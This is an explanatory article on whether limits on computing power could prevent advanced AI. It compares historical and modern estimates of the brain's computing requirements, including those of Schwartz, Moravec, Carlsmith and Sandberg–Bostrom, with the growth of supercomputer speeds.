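# Could a shortage of computing power prevent advanced AI? Forecasts of the largest computers over decades and centuries

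## What a practical limit on AI is

A practical limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is one set by what people can build and pay for, rather than by logic or the laws of physics. The most discussed candidate is computing power, or compute, which is the amount of calculation a computer does or can do. AI systems run on computers, and large computers take money, electricity and years to build. Someone can therefore believe that logic and physics allow a machine as capable as a person, but that nobody will ever build a computer large enough for it.

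The belief that nothing forbids such a machine usually rests on a view of the mind. Schwartz (1988), in *The New Connectionism*, traced part of AI researchers' confidence to two materialist assumptions: that "mind" is a name for the information processing a brain does, and that the brain is a physical object governed by the laws of biochemistry, with no soul involved. If both are true, and a computer can carry out the same processing, the remaining questions are how much computation it takes and whether anyone will have that much.

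### Three kinds of barrier

Some tasks are impossible in principle, however fast the computer. For example, no program can examine every other program and report correctly whether it will ever stop running, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe put human-level AI in the same class. According to University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they hold that the idea of a general AI rests on "fundamental mathematical impossibilities". If they are right, more computing power would not make general AI possible. The usual materialist reply is that brains are physical and think, so physical things can think. But Smith and Landgrebe can accept this and still deny that a computer can do what a brain does, and forecasts of hardware cannot settle that question.

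Other machines are logically possible but would break a law of nature. If engineers kept packing more matter into a computer of fixed size, it would eventually collapse into a black hole, however good the engineers were. Roberts, a physicist who moved into AI, discusses this case in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks the extreme scenarios for AI focus on what is logically possible when they should focus on what is physically possible.

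Some machines are possible but larger than anyone will build. A particle accelerator around the equator would violate no law of physics, but no government is going to pay for one. Computing has similar cases. Fast Company Middle East's *A computer scientist explains why even AI has computational limits* describes problems that a computer could solve in principle but that are, in practice, beyond even the most powerful computers imaginable.

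Different kinds of limit require different evidence. Showing that something is impossible in principle takes a proof, and showing that it is physically impossible takes a physical law. Neither kind of impossibility depends on the date. A practical limit depends on budgets, engineering and how long people will wait, all of which change, so arguing for one requires a forecast.

Arguments do not always separate practical limits from physical ones. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that computing will stop AI short. He starts from physics. A computer has to move data as well as calculate, moving data takes more resources the further it travels, and smaller transistors help with calculation much more than with movement. He adds that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources, and that graphics chips, which do most of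 the arithmetic in AI, no longer improve enough to supply them. He concluded in December 2025 that AI companies had one or perhaps two more years of scaling left before further gains became "physically infeasible". But most of the steps in his argument are about cost. They show that each further gain would cost far more than the last, not that a machine ten or a thousand times larger would break a physical law. His claim is therefore about a practical limit, which someone may overcome with more money or a cheaper method.

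### Units, training and running

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People measure the size of a computation in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A computer that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day, so a job of 10^26 FLOP would take it a little over three years. A machine a hundred times faster would finish that job in under twelve days. People usually compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

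We need both units because an AI model uses compute in two ways. Training is one long computation in which a program adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, until its output is good enough. A developer does this once per model, so the natural measure is a total in FLOP. Inference, or running the finished model, continues for as long as anyone uses it. Its natural measure is a speed, because a system meant to keep pace with a person must do a certain amount of arithmetic every second.

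The compute needed to train a system and the compute needed to run it can differ enormously. To take round numbers, suppose a company has a machine that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s and uses it to train one model for 100 days. That supplies about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the finished model needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at human speed, the same machine can run 100,000 copies at once. So a developer might have far too little compute to train a system but plenty to run it. Conversely, a system that nobody has to train from scratch might run too slowly to be useful.

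Required compute, R, is the computation needed to train or run a given kind of AI. Available compute, A, is what the largest machines of a given date can supply to one project. The shortfall is R divided by A. If a system took 10^30 FLOP to train, the company above would face a shortfall of nearly 1,200, or about three orders of magnitude. R and A must both be totals or both be speeds, and A should count only operations that the machine can keep supplied with data. Dettmers says that a chip could easily reach 10^19 FLOP/s on paper, but that most of it would be useless because the memory could not supply data fast enough.

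R is also harder to pin down than A, because it always depends on the method used to do the task. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example from chess in *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy 1987), a December 1987 reply to an earlier paper of Schwartz's. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with every extra move. The alpha-beta method, which McCarthy discovered in 1956, lets the program abandon a line of play as soon as it is clear that one of the players has a better option elsewhere. McCarthy estimates that this cuts the number of positions to about its square root, provided that the program tries promising moves first. A search that would have ended in 10^12 final positions then ends in about 10^6. A shortfall calculated for the old method would therefore have been about a million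 times too large.

McCarthy's main point was that AI programs failed because nobody knew how to express the common-sense knowledge they needed, not because computers were too slow. If that is the problem, a bigger machine does not help, and R has no definite value until somebody finds a method that works.

### How long a shortfall lasts

A shortfall is a fact about one date. If available compute grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it has reached A × g^t, and the shortfall closes when that equals R. Solving for t gives the closing time:

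t = log(R/A) / log(g)

The logarithms can be in any base, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one. A yearly growth factor of 1.4 is about a doubling every two years, the pace people associate with Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. The table shows how long it takes to close a thousandfold shortfall and, for comparison, a millionfold one.

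| Yearly growth factor g | Thousandfold shortfall | Millionfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20.5 years | 41 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the shortfall, so a millionfold shortfall takes only twice as long to close as a thousandfold one. This reduces the effect of bad estimates of R. If R is a hundred times higher than estimated, the date moves back by about 14 years at g = 1.4, and by less than three years at g = 5. The growth rate matters much more. At g = 1.03, roughly the growth of the world economy, a thousandfold shortfall would take more than 230 years to close.

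The formula assumes that g and R stay constant, which is doubtful for both. If better algorithms cut R by a factor s every year, g × s replaces g. For example, if hardware doubles yearly and software halves the requirement yearly, a thousandfold shortfall closes in five years, instead of ten with hardware growth alone. Growth may also slow, and Dettmers's argument is best read as a prediction that g will soon fall towards 1.

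If A grows steadily at any rate, t is finite, so a large shortfall alone doesn't show that compute will block AI forever. Showing that would require showing that A will level off at a ceiling and that R will stay above it. The ceiling might come from money, energy, or the physics of computing.

### The Landauer limit

Computing requires a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing a bit of information in a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most a little over 3 × 10^20 bits.

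The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy, a measure of uncertainty about its state, of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 whatever its earlier state reduces that entropy to zero. Since total entropy cannot fall on average, the surroundings must gain at least as much by taking in heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested this with a glass bead two micrometres across, which a laser held in water in one of two neighbouring positions that stood for 0 and 1. They erased the bit by lowering the barrier between the positions, pushing the bead towards 0 and raising the barrier again. Slower erasure produced less heat, and the average levelled off at the Landauer limit. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested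 the limit with tiny magnets, which are closer to a real memory device.

The Landauer limit applies to operations that lose information. Plenio and Vitelli (2001) point out in *The physics of forgetting* that a bit can in principle be copied without using energy. Ordinary logic circuits lose information. For example, an AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards would avoid the limit. Frank (2019) argues in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* that such reversible computing leaves room for potentially unlimited gains in efficiency over the long term. The Landauer limit is therefore a firm lower bound on energy use for computers of the usual kind, but a weaker constraint on what people might build in a few centuries. The limit is also stated per erased bit, and a single FLOP on an ordinary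 chip erases many bits, so converting it into FLOP per joule requires an estimate of how many.

### What counts as significant AI

People who disagree about whether compute will run out often have different kinds of AI in mind. The least demanding kind automates particular jobs. R depends on the job, and computers from decades ago were enough for some. In 1987, McCarthy reported that Hitech, Hans Berliner's chess computer, had won the Pennsylvania championship against human players. A shortage of compute could prevent AI from automating some jobs but not others, so it is hard to defend the claim that AI in this sense is out of reach.

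A much higher bar is a single system that matches people at most mental work, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The idea is older than the term, and *Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence* (Cowan and Sharp, 1988) described AI as the attempt to give machines a range of intelligent behaviour comparable with that of humans in similar contexts. No list of tasks determines R for such a system, so forecasters have to estimate it indirectly, from brains or from the trend in existing models.

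Dettmers sets a still higher bar, counting a system as AGI only if it can do everything people do, including physical work. His conclusion depends heavily on this definition, because one of his main reasons for doubting AGI is that data about the physical world are too expensive to collect, a shortage of data rather than compute. He also expects AI to be used everywhere, much as computers and the internet are. A reader concerned with office work could accept nearly all of his essay and still expect AI to change most of the economy.

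Another approach is to emulate a brain by copying it neuron by neuron and running the copy. R then depends on the number of neurons and connections and how often they signal. Schwartz's 1988 estimate of a millionfold shortfall was for this kind of machine. The requirement is mainly for running speed, because a faithful copy of an adult brain would already contain what its owner had learned. Scanning the brain would replace training as the hard part. If a neuron-by-neuron copy would think as a person does, the computing power needed to run it is enough to run human-level AI, and a cleverer design may need far less. That figure does not include the compute developers would need to find such a design by training.

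## Early forecasts of computers and brains, and how they turned out

Jacob Schwartz, a professor at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, estimated that copying a human brain would take a million times the speed of the best computers he expected by the late 1990s. He made the estimate in an essay for *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Ten years later the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same comparison and estimated a requirement 10,000 times lower. Both men also predicted how fast computers would become, and those predictions can now be checked.

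### Schwartz's calculation

Schwartz put the number of neurons in the brain at about 10^11, but allowed that it might be ten times higher. Neurons signal to one another with electrical spikes. As far as anyone knew, the nervous system did not use a spike's exact size or shape, or timing differences smaller than about two milliseconds. He therefore treated each spike as one bit and estimated a neuron's output at about 100 bits per second.

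Spikes reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. Each neuron has about 10^4 input synapses, which gives 10^15 for the whole brain. Schwartz believed the brain stores its knowledge in the long-term strengths of synapses, and he thought one byte (eight bits) might be enough to record each strength. Four more bytes would describe a synapse's short-term chemical state, which depends on the signals it has recently received.

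To work out what one neuron does next, a computer has to combine about 10^4 bytes of input with 4 × 10^4 bytes describing the synapses, and it has to do this 100 times a second. That means handling 5 × 10^6 bytes every second. Schwartz put the arithmetic, very roughly, at 10^7 operations per neuron per second, or about two operations per byte. So the whole brain needs:

10^11 neurons × 10^7 operations per neuron per second = 10^18 operations per second

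He was less careful about memory. One byte for each of 10^15 synapses is 10^15 bytes, but he gave the brain's long-term memory as 10^16. This slip does not affect his speed estimate, and it is well within the factor of roughly 100 by which he said his estimates were uncertain. That uncertainty puts the speed anywhere from 10^16 to 10^20.

Schwartz's more important caveat was that a rate "many orders of magnitude lower" might be enough if somebody discovered the logical content of the brain's activity. The factor of 100 allows for mistakes in counting synapses and spikes, but not for the possibility that a program could leave out most of what synapses do because it makes no difference to thought.

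Schwartz did not expect anyone to find out soon. Nobody knew how many types of neuron there were, and he complained that theorists modelled them all as identical switches, although under a microscope they differ as much as garden shrubs do from giant redwoods. He did think the brain's speed offered one clue. People form a coherent perception in little more than ten times the reaction time of a single neuron, so the brain cannot work through a long chain of steps. But he thought hundreds of different designs would fit that constraint.

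He forecast that the largest supercomputers of the next decade would probably not exceed 10^12 operations per second, a millionth of the brain's rate. A large disk in 1988 held about 10^9 bytes, and he doubted that even a supercomputer with hundreds of much better disks would reach 1 percent of the brain's storage capacity within ten years.

Schwartz had already written a New York University technical report, *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, in 1986 (reused as the text of an artwork in Chan 2021, *AI REDACTED*). According to McCarthy's *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, the report presumed that AI programs are held back mainly by combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step of a search. This is a separate reason to expect a shortage of compute, because the computation a search needs can keep growing with the size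 of the problem, whereas the brain calculation gives one fixed target.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's speed from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already programmed into robots, rather than from synapses. He took the amount of computing those programs used and scaled it up to the whole brain. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so it is similar but not identical to a FLOP.

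Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. The optic nerve, which carries the retina's output, has about a million fibres, each signalling edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections therefore take 10^8 instructions, and ten images a second take 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so it would need 10^14 instructions per second.

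The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that computation is proportional to volume. By his figures, the retina has 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have lowered the estimate by a factor of 100, to 10^12 instructions per second, which the fastest supercomputers of 1998 already reached. Volume may still be the better guide, because neurons in the brain are generally larger than those in the retina and have many more connections.

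Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to one running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure of 10^14 for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so this comparison is weak evidence for his figure.

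Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, against Schwartz's 10^7. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without tracking each one. Schwartz's caveat allowed for this kind of simplification, and the retina shows that it is possible where people know what the tissue does. The main disagreement between the two estimates is whether the rest of the brain can be simplified as much. Nobody could test this in 1998 because nobody knew what most of the rest was computing.

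Moravec thought that supercomputers would pass 10^14 instructions per second within a decade, and that the same power would reach cheap machines, at about $1,000, in the 2020s and home computers before 2030. He said that computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, between 17 and 18 doublings short of 10^14. At one doubling a year, computers would have reached that level around 2016, and at one every 18 months, around 2024. His dates therefore allowed for a slowdown, although he expected progress to speed up if anything. He recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about three micrometres across, had wrongly predicted an end to chip progress.

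In a survey written for an anniversary conference on AI, Schmidhuber (2007) said that hardware had been getting roughly 1,000 times faster per euro every decade, which is about one doubling a year. He credited much of the practical progress in AI during the 1990s and 2000s to this trend, and pointed out that Deep Blue ran a fairly standard algorithm. His paper looked ahead 25 years, from 2006 to 2031. If the rate he reported had continued throughout that period, a euro would buy about 30 million times as much computing in 2031 as in 2006.

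### What the record shows

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, using Linpack, a test that times a machine as it solves a very large set of linear equations. The table shows the first machines on the list to pass 10^12, 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s, with an earlier and a later record for comparison.

| List | Fastest machine | Linpack speed (FLOP/s) | Yearly growth factor since the row above |
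|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 6.0 × 10^10 | |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.07 × 10^12 | 2.1 |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 | 1.9 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.10 × 10^18 | 1.6 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | 1.74 × 10^18 | 1.2 |

Schwartz's forecast was very good. In November 1997, almost ten years after his essay, the record was about 1.3 × 10^12, a third above his ceiling. The fastest Cray supercomputer of 1988 reached about 2 × 10^9 on Linpack, so his ceiling allowed for a roughly 500-fold increase.

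Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached his figure for the brain 25 years after ASCI Red reached his figure for the machine. Speed grew by a factor of about 1.03 million in that time, or 1.74 times a year, which is a doubling every 15 months. Moravec's supercomputers arrived early, with IBM's BlueGene/L passing 10^14 in 2005, seven years after his paper. The two estimates for the brain differed by a factor of ten thousand, and the largest machines reached them 17 years apart.

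Growth was slower in each successive row. The last row covers only 29 months, and records come in jumps, so the 1.2 may exaggerate the slowdown. The list also misses many of the largest AI machines, because their owners mostly do not enter them. But the second thousandfold increase took 14 years, compared with 11 for the first.

The cheap machines arrived when Moravec predicted. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It is rated at about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

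The RTX 5090 falls far short of Moravec's target for memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, and the card has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. He had also observed that computers throughout history had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. The card's designers dropped that ratio because graphics and many AI programs reuse the same data many times.

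The rate that Schmidhuber reported did not last. Nvidia's best gaming card of late 2006, the GeForce 8800 GTX, cost $599 and ran at about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The RTX 5090, released 18 years later, is 300 times faster at a little over three times the price, so a dollar bought about 90 times as much speed. At a thousandfold gain every decade, it would have bought more than 200,000 times as much.

### Why Linpack speeds and AI chip speeds differ

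Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 decimal digits of each number. Scientists need this precision because simulations, such as those of the weather, repeat their calculations so many times that small rounding errors can build up and spoil the result. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers because each output depends on sums of many terms, in which small errors mostly cancel out. AI developers therefore use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

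Shorter numbers take much less hardware and time to process. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, and shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 9.9 × 10^14 in 16-bit, nearly 15 times as much. Both ratings are theoretical maximums that chips rarely reach in use, whereas a Linpack score is measured.

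Ignoring the difference between 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic can make an AI cluster look far more powerful than it is. In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Their 16-bit ratings add up to about 10^20 FLOP/s, 57 times El Capitan's Linpack score, but their 64-bit ratings add up to 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than four times that score.

Schwartz's 10^18 is closer to the low-precision figure, because he described synapses with single bytes. By that measure, the largest machines reached his figure for the brain before 2022. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku passed 10^18 in 2020 on a version of Linpack that allows most of the work to be done in low precision, and the xAI cluster is at the top of his range on paper.

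But his calculation also requires reading about 5 × 10^15 bytes of synapse data 100 times every second, and Linpack hardly tests how fast a computer can move data. On HPCG, a companion test that depends heavily on fetching data from memory, Frontier scored about 1.4 × 10^16, little more than 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Its speed on a neuron-by-neuron copy would probably fall between the two scores, so Frontier might not be able to run one at full speed.

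### Why reaching the brain figure did not produce AI

Nobody has used Frontier to run a human brain. Even if it is fast enough, no one has the necessary data on which neurons connect to which and how strongly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Schwartz's figure for the human brain, 10^11 neurons, is about 700,000 times as large. In 1988 he had described ignorance of the brain's wiring as an obstacle alongside the shortage of speed, and that obstacle did not shrink as computers grew more powerful.

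BlueGene/L in 2005 is only a limited test of Moravec's estimate, because nobody tried to build a general AI with it. Moravec had predicted that people would use machines costing tens of millions of dollars for physical simulations that nothing else could do, not to imitate a single person when human labor was cheap. He expected AI to arrive only once the hardware cost less than a human.

He wrote that something similar had happened between 1960 and 1990, when computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful but the typical AI program kept running at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell, research groups multiplied, and each new generation of machines went into giving researchers their own cheaper computers. Chess was the exception, because manufacturers lent their best machines for the publicity. So the record speed overstates the compute available for AI whenever nobody is willing to use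 it for AI.

Moravec was wrong about how long that would last. Companies already buy some of the world's largest computers for AI, well before a $1,000 computer can substitute for a person. A $20 million machine that imitates one human is a poor investment, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for. Moravec foresaw this kind of copying. He expected that supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would do the learning once, and that the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot it sold. If each robot ran 10^14 instructions per second, the factory machine would run 10^17, and a year of training on it would take about 3 × 10^24 instructions.

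## How much computing a human-level system needs to run

Schwartz and Moravec each used a single line of argument to estimate the brain's computing power, at 10^18 and 10^14 operations per second respectively. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares estimates from four. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

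Carlsmith estimated what computing speed would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain performs, given the right software. He left aside how hard that software would be to create, and he assumed that memory and data transfer would not limit the machine's speed. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

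### Counting what neurons do

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. The simplest models use one FLOP per arrival to adjust the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per arrival to cover learning and the more complicated electrical effects of a spike. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

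A program must also work out when each neuron fires. Modeling a neuron as a crude on-off unit, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s when updated every 0.1 milliseconds. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the same figures as before. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the range, because Carlsmith chose the ends of his ranges loosely and with one another in mind.

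Carlsmith's range depends heavily on counting operations per spike rather than per unit of time, because most synapses are idle at any given moment. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Schwartz's estimate is above Carlsmith's range mainly because he counted 100 updates a second for every synapse.

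The estimate could be too low if single neurons do more than these models assume. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, which may do calculations of their own. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 FLOP/s if applied to every neuron in the brain. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight, because a smaller network might work and because a model may not need to predict every spike exactly to reproduce thinking.

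The mechanistic estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith imagined applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip that nobody understood. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip actually delivers about 10^14, or 200,000 times less. The brain might likewise need many synapses for each useful step. Recordings from animals also support this possibility. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can be described with only about ten variables.

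Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more convincing, though he admitted that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a reason not to trust simple models too far. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

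### Choosing a level of detail

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. They listed levels of detail at which a computer might copy a brain and estimated the computing speed each would need. For most levels, they multiplied the number of things the program must track by the FLOP needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second.

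| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Updates per second | Speed needed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^8 groups with 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons with 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state within neurons | 10^15 compartments, ten variables each | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolites (small molecules) | 100 concentrations in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^4 | 10^25 |
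| Proteins | 1,000 concentrations in each compartment | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | Ten states for each protein | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 100 states or locations for each protein | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The computing requirement rises by 28 orders of magnitude from the top of the table to the bottom, and by 25 from spiking neurons to single molecules. Nearly half of the 28 come from the last step, to simulating individual molecules. That step requires tracking 10,000 times as many things and updating them a billion times as often, because molecules move much faster than concentrations change.

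These numbers are rough even for this subject. Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons doesn't match its own inputs, which multiply out to 10^19. Other people's estimates for similar levels of detail can differ by far more. In 2018, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, well over ten orders of magnitude below the roadmap's figure for single molecules.

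The last row is also out of reach for any ordinary computer on Earth. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, erasing one bit per FLOP at 10^43 FLOP/s would take about 3 × 10^22 watts, more than 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet. A brain contains all those molecules and runs on 20 watts, so simulating a physical process in full detail can take vastly more energy than the process itself.

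So whether emulation looks easy or impossible depends on the level of detail chosen. In an informal poll at an emulation workshop, most people seemed to think the right level lay between spiking neurons and metabolites. That range still spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power, and Carlsmith suspected that attendees of such workshops are not a representative sample.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, objected in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation*, that the report was not a real roadmap. In his view, it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from how it behaves. Until someone can do that for neurons, nobody can say which details an emulation can leave out.

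A system that only has to perform the brain's tasks, which is what Carlsmith asked about, could leave out more.

### Scaling up from programs that do part of the job

Carlsmith used newer programs to repeat Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power from the retina, an approach he called the functional method. The programs were neural networks that two research groups had trained to predict the spikes the retina's output cells send to the brain. Carlsmith estimated that such networks would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, compared with Moravec's 10^9. His estimate for the whole brain depended on whether he scaled by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. It ranged from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s using the newer networks and from 10^12 to 10^15 using Moravec's figure.

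Estimates based on the same piece of tissue therefore differ by eight orders of magnitude. Part of the gap exists because Moravec's programs only had to find edges and movement, while the networks had to predict spike trains. Carlsmith also thought the networks might be much larger than necessary, because researchers had built them to predict accurately, not to save computation.

He made another attempt with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise around ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that fully human-level recognition would cost 100 times more, and that it occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons:

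10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other assumptions gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith called the inputs "very made-up" and doubted that the question had a definite answer. He compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. But the result gives weak support to his main range, because a figure well above 10^17 requires assuming that the program does only about a thousandth of the work done by 1 percent of the primary visual cortex.

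### What 20 watts allows

A brain cannot do more than its energy supply permits. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used this to calculate how far all of its nerve signals together could travel in a second. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and a signal jumps from gap to gap. The fibre's membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and each jump discharges it. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, put the capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so the energy of one jump is:

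½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

In Merkle's account, the brain uses about 25 watts, of which 10 are available for signals. Those 10 watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 signal jumps a second.

Merkle needed the distance between synapses to convert jumps into synapse operations. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for a chain of at most 100 synapses with a delay of one millisecond each. The signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so he assumed one synapse per millimetre. This is the weakest step because it counts only the synapses on one path, whereas a fibre in the cortex makes a new synapse every few thousandths of a millimetre. But those fine stretches mostly lack insulation and use more energy per millimetre, so the errors partly cancel. Merkle combined this calculation with estimates from synapse counts and the retina to reach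 a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

Merkle's bound depends on how nerves work, but the Landauer limit gives a more general bound. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and leaves 8, so it erases at least 8. An ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore reach about 10^21 FLOP/s. Known designs for multiplier circuits erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the figure to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

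The brain might escape this limit by using reversible operations. Carlsmith therefore relied more on evidence that the brain uses far more energy than the limit requires. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum for one bit, and it may not carry much more than one bit. He also calculated that the brain breaks down at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second of ATP, the chemical that cells use to carry energy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit the requirement to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Most, but not all, of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith agreed that the brain's energy supply limits the requirement to roughly 10^21 FLOP/s or less.

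### Comparing wiring

Carlsmith's communication method, the one he investigated least, estimates the brain's computing from how fast it moves information. Christiano's rough figures are 10^9 bytes per second over long distances within the brain and 10^11 between nearby neurons. The V100 moves data faster at both ranges. If evolution and chip designers struck a similar balance between moving data and calculating, the brain would do no more arithmetic per second than a V100, which does 10^14 FLOP/s.

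The research project AI Impacts reached a higher figure using a test of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. The supercomputers it looked at had 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing speed for each link they could follow per second. Treating each spike at a synapse as a link followed gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, which suggests that the ratio of communication to arithmetic varies too much to infer one from the other.

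### Whether the brain is an upper or a lower bound

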